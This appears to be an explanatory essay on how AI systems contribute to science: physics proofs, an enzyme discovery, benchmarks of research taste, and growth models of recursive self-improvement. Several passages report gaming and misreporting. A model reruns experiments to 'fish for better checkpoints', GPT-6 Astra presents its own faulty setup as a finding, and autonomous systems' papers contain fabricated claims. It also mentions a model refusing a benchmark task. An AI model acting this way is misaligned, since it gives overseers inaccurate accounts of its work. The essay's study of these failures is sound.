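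The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed, which every other agent also missed, was a little more like that. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, much as Newton worked back from the planets' orbits to a law of gravity. But the solution depended partly on a play on the terms in the question, so this failure is weak evidence. GPT-6 Astra also did much worse on questions that nobody has answered. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and four AI judges credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 14.0% of them on average. Unsolved problems tend to be harder in every way, though, so the gap may have little to do with building theories.

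AI has sometimes supplied the important guess as well as the derivation. Early in 2026, Andrew Strominger of Harvard was stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Strominger and three other physicists then spent a week checking the result and writing it up. He had picked the problem because physicists understood it well enough to state it clearly. ChatGPT's guess concerned what follows from the accepted theory of gluons, so a proof was enough to confirm it.

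### Chandrasekaran's proposal for quantum gravity

Quantum gravity needs a new theory. Physicists often try to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics by applying quantum rules to small ripples in a fixed spacetime. They call the smallest units of these ripples gravitons. This approach works at low energies, but more precise calculations give infinite answers.

On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, proposed an approach to quantizing gravity that doesn't start from a fixed spacetime. He developed the paper, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, with GPT-6 Astra.

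A causal diamond is the region of spacetime containing every event that one flash of light could influence and that could in turn influence a second, later flash. Its boundary consists of two surfaces, one formed by light spreading out from the first flash and the other by light converging on the second. Einstein's equations constrain the values that the gravitational field can have on this boundary. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints with non-quantum mathematics, then applies quantum rules to the smaller set of quantities that remain free to vary. He also needs a clock that doesn't depend on anything outside the diamond, so he uses, roughly, how far a light ray travels before it reaches the edge where the two surfaces meet. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds together, matching the quantities on their shared boundaries and adding up the contributions of all the possible states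 there.

Chandrasekaran reports that these sums are finite. As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear, which is the number from which physicists work out a probability. His answer is finite, although the usual method of expanding in powers of the strength of gravity gives an infinite one. A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln(1 + 1/g)

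If g is 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. But if you expand in powers of g before integrating, the first term is 1/x, whose integral from 1 to infinity is infinite. The infinity here comes from the method of calculation, and Chandrasekaran thinks the same is true of his gravitons.

He also derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, which is a quarter of its horizon area in Planck units. For large black holes, he gets the same small correction that the physicist Ashoke Sen found by another method. At low energies, his theory gives Einstein's equations as an approximation.

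Chandrasekaran seems to have chosen the question and the assumptions himself. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that, over months of work, the model processed about 400 million tokens and helped with some of the calculations and proofs. In October, when he described how he uses AI in his research, he said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments.

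Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI, divided the work in much the same way for an October paper on describing the weak nuclear force on a lattice, a grid of points that makes certain calculations well defined. In a passage quoted in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he writes that he proposed a strategy, revised it several times with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and arrived at a proof led by the model.

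### Oppenheim's objections

The next day, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, argued that Chandrasekaran hadn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. The classical (non-quantum) part of the calculation looks sound to him, but his doubts begin where Chandrasekaran turns classical quantities into quantum ones. In classical mechanics, position times momentum equals momentum times position, but in quantum mechanics the two products differ. One classical theory can therefore lead to several quantum theories, depending on the order in which a physicist writes the terms. Physicists can also solve the restrictions on the diamond's surface in more than one way, and Oppenheim expects the results to differ.

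These objections resemble Deutsch's complaint about the Demeter myth. If the same recipe produces many theories and nothing in the problem favours one over the others, their details are easy to vary.

Oppenheim suggests three checks for any quantum theory of gravity. The table sets his objections beside what Chandrasekaran offers on each point.

| What the theory should do | What Chandrasekaran offers | Oppenheim's objection |
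|---|---|---|
| Give a black hole's entropy by counting its microscopic states | The expected entropy, from a kind of sum over the states inside | This is an older argument that doesn't count states, and the proof that there are finitely many assumes what it sets out to show |
| Give the same physics however people label the points of spacetime | An appendix arguing that his formulation of gravity satisfies a list of axioms | He imposes this symmetry as an axiom and doesn't show that any theory satisfies the axioms |
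| Turn into general relativity when quantum effects are small | A derivation of Einstein's equations as an approximation | The derivation relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that drives change over time, which he never constructs |

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this general approach and check the paper against each one. They listed 21 and judged that Chandrasekaran solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim says he hasn't checked every detail of their work.

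Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that he defends a rival theory, but these objections don't depend on it. They are specific enough that other physicists can settle them by checking the proofs. Unless someone fills the gaps, Chandrasekaran has interesting calculations but not yet a theory. According to the same article, the paper covers only empty space and makes no prediction that anyone can measure for now. Unlike Arago in 1818, an experimenter would therefore not know what to look for.

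Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that the mathematician Peter Woit dismissed the paper as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI, while the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri observed that the work in it would once have taken years. That speed makes checking more urgent, because Oppenheim expects many more papers like this one and physicists have no equivalent of Lean to check them.

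GPT-6 Astra hasn't passed the test Altman put to Deutsch, which was to solve quantum gravity and tell the story of how it did so. The theory isn't established, and a person chose the problem. Even if physicists repaired every gap in the theory, most of the story would be Chandrasekaran's, unless the record of those 400 million tokens showed that the model had supplied central ideas, such as starting from the paths of light. The model would then deserve much of the credit for the conjecture.

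### An enzyme system that nobody can explain yet

In biology, AI agents have found an enzyme system that certainly exists, but nobody knows what it does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Some bacteria use them to detect viruses.

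Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent read a stretch of viral DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and noticed that a short sequence kept recurring. The instructions hadn't mentioned repeats, according to smartmania.cz's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists to review.

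Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase enzyme, a neighbouring gene, and between 3 and 21 evenly spaced repeats. Biologists already knew about the enzyme. The repeats look like those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. Experiments led by people showed that cells make short RNA molecules from the repeats, as they do with CRISPR. But the gaps between the repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing. According to smartmania.cz, the team hasn't yet shown that the enzyme is active.

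Biologists took about twenty years to explain CRISPR's repeats. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in a bacterium in 1987. In 2005 several groups found that the DNA between the repeats often matched the DNA of viruses, and some of them guessed that bacteria keep these pieces as a record of past infections. If so, a bacterium should become resistant to a virus when it acquires a piece of that virus's DNA between its repeats. An experiment confirmed this prediction in 2007. CRISPR's short RNAs guide its cutting proteins, and Anthropic has suggested by analogy that ART's short RNAs may guide the enzyme, but nobody has tested this guess.

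People also dispute who found ART first. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had come across the same enzymes in 2022 and studied them ever since. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. It also reports that Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said Mestre had been discussing them with colleagues for years. Mestre hadn't published his findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. He said his team had identified the repeats more than a year earlier, using the same viral RNA measurements that Claude later retrieved.

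Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists have no access to them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre calls the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his own but says he can't show that the company took his work deliberately. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's description understates how much people guided the search. The company's scientists had given the agents five example enzymes and, according to The Irish Times, didn't describe their exact prompts.

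This is Deutsch's attribution problem, and seeing the agents' prompts would help to solve it. If the prompts directed the agents to jumbo phages, the unusually large viruses in which Mestre had found the enzymes, people supplied much of the knowledge. If the agents were told only to look for interesting new enzymes, and Mestre's drafts never reached the training data, the agent recognised the repeats for itself. Mestre would still have been first, but the agent's independent finding would also be a discovery, as it would be for a person.

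### Language models and social scientists as theorists

A fair comparison between AI and human theorists would give both the same problem and test their answers against the same data. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis et al., September 2026) reports such a comparison between 25 language models, 13 professors and 60 doctoral students. They had to explain why some academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality and others don't.

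The researchers collected about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. They recorded 13 features of each paper, such as its discipline and the estimated share of women among its authors. They then used a machine-learning program to find which features, and which of the 78 possible pairs, best predicted whether a paper discussed inequality.

Before seeing these results, each theorist chose the five features and three pairs of features they expected to matter most, and predicted whether each would make a discussion of inequality more or less likely. They did this for both race and gender, which made four tasks. They also explained their choices in writing and drew diagrams of the causes behind the single features, which could include unmeasured causes.

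For single features, the score is the number of correct choices minus the number with the direction reversed, all divided by five. Suppose three of your five features are among the program's top five, and you have the right direction for two of them and the wrong one for the third. Your score is (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing averages 0. The table also gives each group's score when Li and colleagues averaged its members' predictions.

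| Task | Average person | Average AI model | People's pooled prediction | Models' pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model clearly beat the average person on pairs for race and did slightly better on single features for gender. They were about equal on the other two tasks. Pooling predictions helped people more than models, because people's mistakes were more varied and partly cancelled out. On single features for race, people's pooled prediction was significantly better than the models'. The models' written explanations were also more alike. By a measure of similarity in meaning, two people's explanations were on average about 2.2 times as far apart as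 two models'.

Expertise made little difference on single features. On pairs of features for gender, the hardest task, the 17 people who had published on inequality averaged 0.118, compared with −0.042 for the other people and −0.013 for the models. Only the gap between experts and other people was statistically significant, and it appeared in one of the four tasks, so this is weak evidence that experts have an advantage on hard problems. Experts, students and models all tended to miss one of the best predictors of whether a paper discussed race, the share of women among its authors. Only 18 of the 98 theorists chose it correctly.

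The models wrote more elaborate theories than people did, with about seven causal paths and five unmeasured causes per diagram, compared with about five and two. Two senior academics who didn't know who had written the theories rated the models' work more highly, and so did an AI judge. But more elaborate theories didn't predict any better. An unmeasured cause that adds nothing to a theory's account of the facts is like the marriage contract in the Demeter myth. Experts may reward such additions, which is a risk for anyone who grades or trains AI theorists on expert ratings.

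The scores test predictions, not explanations. Many causal explanations could lead someone to pick the same five features, and the program found only correlations. The researchers also supplied the 13 features, so the program didn't have to work out what to measure. Li and colleagues mention two newer AI systems, AUTOCOG and Auto-Psych, that design psychology experiments and run them on people recruited online. So far these systems have rediscovered and improved on existing explanations of familiar effects, such as why some series of coin tosses seem random.

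After seeing the program's results, the theorists could revise their explanations. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did, on average. People revised more when their predictions had been worse, but how much a model revised had almost nothing to do with how wrong its predictions had been. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have written new explanations from everything in the conversation instead of repairing the old ones. Revising a successful theory as readily as a failed one is a response to new information, but it doesn't eliminate errors in Popper's sense. The models' theories also grew. For race, their diagrams went from an average of 6.6 causal paths to 8.3, while people's stayed about the same size.

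## Whether AI can choose its own problems and find its own errors

Popper's cycle begins with a problem and ends with the elimination of errors, which leads to a new problem. AI systems have become strong at the middle step, working out a possible answer. But Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis and Chandrasekaran chose quantum gravity, and another physicist, Oppenheim, published the faults in Chandrasekaran's theory. Sceptics therefore now tend to think machines lag behind people at the first and last steps, finding a problem worth solving and criticising their own answers. King thinks machines can already automate the individual components of science, but that people are still better at finding questions that are important and not merely tractable. Deutsch goes further and thinks a program that can't choose its own aims isn't thinking at all.

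### A question as good as Riemann's

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recounts a conversation from the week after Alpöge's announcement. A fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has independently come up with a question comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replied that sceptics are moving the goalposts faster than ever. He imagined the same colleague, years from now, watching an AI surround the Sun with solar collectors and dismissing it as simple engineering.

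He argues more convincingly that mathematicians take years to agree that a question is important, and that the best AI models have been able to do research-level mathematics independently for less than a year. No question posed by an AI has had time to become famous. The history of Riemann's conjecture supports this. Riemann mentioned it in a short paper about counting primes, said he had briefly tried to prove it, and moved on because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. It became famous only after other mathematicians found out how much depended on it.

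This shows that the test is unfair, but not that AI would pass a fair one. A fairer test would use a measure that builds up faster than fame. For example, specialists could read questions from people and from AI without knowing which were which, and the organisers could count how many of each kind the specialists were still working on a year later.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) grants that AI is very good at recombining known ideas but argues that no AI has yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a mathematical problem. This matters for choosing problems because a good question often needs a new concept. Nobody could have asked whether the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on a line before someone extended the function to complex numbers. It is too early to say whether Alpöge and Claude's proof contains a new framework.

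### Agents that pick their own questions

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let a coding agent choose what to study. He told it to look for problems in other fields that recent technologies might help with, discard candidates with known weaknesses, and get a critique from a different model. He also set the broad area in one or two sentences, but people gave no other research input. All five runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a conference workshop. When Fujimura changed the sentences that set the area during development, the agent's questions tended to change a great deal too, so even a short instruction can determine much of what an agent chooses to study.

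A much larger experiment ran for 12 weeks with 936 agents. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that, in a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Agents can easily answer questions of this kind, which fits King's distinction between tractable and important questions. Still, the 20% figure is evidence against the claim that agents never find a new problem.

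The agents in *A Society of Researchers* (2026) seem to have chosen a more useful problem. About ten thousand of them belong to a system in which AI laboratories propose research and the society decides what to fund. After reading the literature, the laboratories chose to study growing a language model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One laboratory reported that a grown model needed about 30% less computing to reach the same quality. The topic already existed, and nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers yet, but a 30% reduction would matter to anyone who trains models.

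To choose problems well, a researcher has to judge proposals before anyone has carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, for 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. Before the researchers talked through their disagreements, they agreed with each other barely more often than chance. The test doesn't measure whether the proposals they preferred would have worked.

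### What TasteVal measures

Machines were choosing experiments long before they chose questions. In the 2000s King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models choose experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another task, not used in the test, as an example. The goal is to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) writes all the code and runs it, and the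 tested model reads the report and decides what to try next. The tested model can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would reach it in about 17 hours. The 2.3 figure is an average over seven tasks, because the model refused to do the eighth. Results varied so much between tasks that the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

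The 2.3 figure measures speed, not the quality of the model's final results or the originality of its ideas. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn kept programming skill out of the comparison by holding the coding agent constant. This also excluded anything a researcher might notice while writing the code or reading its raw output. That seems to have mattered little for the models, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it had to do both the research and the coding. A bigger omission is the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn made themselves. They also supplied a quick way to score each attempt. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times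 the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been allowed to see their scores. But working scientists rarely have a scoring program, so the drop is still a reason not to apply the 2.3 figure to research in general.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a Claude model search the literature for the components of 540 of the final submissions. The model found no component that was entirely new. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either; 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% altered a known part. People evidently don't invent much in 40 hours of computing on a set problem, so this result doesn't prove that the models can only recombine, and it is weak evidence about whether people can do something that machines can't.

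### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

A proposal can seem original because nobody has found out yet why it won't work. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford studied this in 2025 by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an idea from either a language model or a human researcher. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea. In earlier work, reviewers who read only the proposals had judged the model's ideas more novel but less feasible than the human ones. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the model's advantage disappeared once the ideas were carried out, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher.

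The models in that study are now well out of date, so Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, ran a harder test with newer ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing to invent a better way to train language models. Their methods were compared with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seems to be copied from earlier ones, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training. Newer models that had probably read the paper also failed to match it, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea. This is a single task, and a demanding one, because the human method was more successful than most human ideas.

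*ScientistTwo* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, reporting that its own autonomous system writes papers good enough for the leading AI conferences to accept, though not to single out as highlights. Both results could be right, because conferences accept many competent papers that add little to what people knew. An agent could reach that standard long before it could invent a training method that others want to use.

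### Finding one's own errors

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. Graders marked the work by hand, and no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a critic because a model that can't recognise a better answer is unlikely to replace its own.

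*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a good example from an earlier round, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A critical researcher would have asked what else could have caused so many blank answers.

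In other cases, agents found the faults but didn't correct them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents had six days and a budget of thousands of dollars to try to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. AI tools that the agents used to review their drafts had raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. They had also abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, after tests on poor data. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach,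 but it suggests that noticing an error and changing course because of it are separate abilities.

Sometimes a model can tell that an improvement isn't real but pursues a higher score anyway. In Owen and Bye's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it understood that the improvement wasn't real. By contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn's strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

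AI models can still be good critics in some settings. GPT-6 Astra caught errors in the physicists' own solutions to their 50 unpublished problems, though each problem had a definite answer. Self-criticism may also improve when a model spends longer on it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included no gain.

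### What outside checks can supply

People are often poor critics of their own ideas too. Popper thought science owes its objectivity to scientists criticising one another, since individuals are usually biased towards their own theories. So an AI system might not need to be a good critic of itself if something else could criticise its ideas.

The proof checker Lean finds errors in mathematical proofs almost perfectly. When a proof fails, Lean identifies the step that doesn't follow, and a model can try again thousands of times without a person reading anything. But Lean would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it can't help anyone decide what to prove.

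An experiment can expose an error shared by the model, its developers and every author in its training data. But it doesn't show which assumption was wrong, a problem astronomers faced when Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted paths. The experiment itself may also be faulty, as GPT-6 Astra's was, and then a critic has to notice the fault before the result is useful.

Other models can criticise things that no program can test, such as a vague argument or a dull question. But they may share the author's mistakes, because they learned from much of the same text, and they can miss whatever the paper leaves out. In the experiment with 936 agents, reviewers that ran the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers reading only the text had missed. Fujimura's system uses a reviewer from another model family that reruns the study from its records. People still need to check the reviewers,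 though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which only 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human readers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

### Groups of differing models

If a model's copies share its blind spots, the obvious remedy is to use critics that differ from it. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep discoveries are more likely to come from varied teams of AI agents than from a single very powerful one. One of their examples is stomach ulcers. For decades most doctors blamed excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers continued to pursue the bacterial theory anyway, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence for it. If everyone had responded to the 1954 study in the same way, the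 correct theory might have disappeared.

They also rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled problem solving as a search for the highest number on a large circle of numbers. One searcher might check the numbers 1, 5 and 11 places ahead, move if it finds a higher one, and stop when none of them is higher. Another searcher, which checks 2, 3 and 8 places ahead, may be able to continue from there. In Hong and Page's simulations, a random group of searchers often did better than a group of the best individual searchers, because the best ones tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places.

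This is a good argument for variety in producing ideas, but it leaves out the difficulty of criticizing them. Every searcher in the model can read the number at each place, so they never disagree about whether a move is an improvement. Scientists comparing two explanations have no such number. If a group's members each prefer their own answers, as the models in Epoch's trial did, adding members will produce more proposals without making it easier to choose among them.

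The evidence from actual groups of agents is mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites findings that teams of agents did worse than their best member and that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, although some of this work used older models. In the 936-agent experiment, agents often publicly withdrew mistaken claims, but the study concluded that interaction wasn't enough to ensure rigour. Different models also don't necessarily think differently. In Li and colleagues' comparison of theorists, the language models' explanations were much more alike than people's.

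Engineers can deliberately make agents differ from one another. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory in which some agents independently propose questions, another judges whether the questions are new, important and feasible, and agents can reject one another's work at every stage. The agents that evaluate a claim see different information from those that produced it, which should make them less likely to repeat its assumptions. This approach seems more promising than merely mixing models from several companies. An agent that reruns the experiment or looks for a rival explanation can find errors that an agent rereading the draft would miss, even if both use the same model.

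Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in a set of studies, then giving the studies to a group of different models and to several copies of the best single model, at equal cost. The test should count both the errors each group finds and those it corrects, because the agents in the study of unpublished papers found many faults they never fixed.

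## When better research tools make research speed itself up

An AI system that finds a better way to train AI systems is helping to build its own successors. AlphaEvolve did this when it slightly shortened Gemini's training. If a successor is also a better researcher, it may find the next improvement sooner.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

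Good's conclusion requires that each improvement make the next one no harder to find, which he didn't prove. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the explosion Good predicted doesn't "unquestionably" follow. Ideas may become harder to find, or the machines may run short of something else that research requires. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect such obstacles to prevent an explosion.

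Good's premise is also stronger than he needed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One of them starts alone, and after two months its two papers have made the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same computers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair will finish them in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes six papers, they will need three months, and progress slows down. At four papers the pace stays the same, because two researchers write twice as many papers as one in the same time.

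### The growth model

Economists describe the same contest with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = a · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much work a given set of chips can do with it. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers of a given ability. The constant a sets the overall pace.

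The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage falls by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, each time the software doubles in quality.

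Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the formula and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

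The table compares two sets of values, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 5.6 years | 21 years |
| Time for endless doublings | 7.5 years | Never |

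The last row follows the same arithmetic as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to 1 even though it never ends. If each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take about 15 times as long as the first, since 1/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 15.

At the start, the two cases would be hard to tell apart. The second doubling takes 5.6 months when r is 1.2 and 6.4 months when r is 0.8, and nobody can measure the quality of AI software that precisely. Progress can also be very fast while it is slowing down. In an example from Forethought with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

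### Why the doublings have to stop

No real process could follow the left-hand column to its end, because software can't become infinitely good in seven and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers use the formula because it may describe progress well for a while, just as exponential growth describes a bacterial colony until its food runs out.

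Hardware is one limit, because a given set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, and even the best possible software can't get unlimited results from them. As software approaches that limit, further improvements become extremely hard to find and r falls below 1. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore includes the distance to this limit in its model, along with r and the initial speed-up. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above human ability, since humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

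The other limit is the time needed to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that if it has any minimum, however short, capability can't become infinite by any particular date. With a minimum of one week, developers could complete at most 52 rounds a year, each with a finite gain. The largest training runs now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In the left-hand column, each doubling of the software from the twelfth onwards has to take less than three months.

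Developers could probably shorten training runs by improving one model repeatedly instead of retraining it from scratch, or by using some of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. But training time is unlikely to approach zero. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while machines replace people in the research process, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the time between generations stops falling, and finally level off.

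Ord also points out that the formula describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, not necessarily in intelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That would give a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers once AI systems can match experts at today's running costs, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. They conclude that gains in ability could speed up research more than the formula implies. The same point is equally a reason to doubt that more copies of the same system would be enough.

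### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Ideas usually get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed in 2020 that research productivity had fallen in fields from farming to medicine. For example, they found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This finding shows that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is only about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period. So r for chips was about 5, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Forethought gives similar figures for computing hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for the chips used in AI. But better chips have to be manufactured before anyone can use them, which slows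 the feedback. Researchers therefore focus on r for software, because developers can use better software almost immediately.

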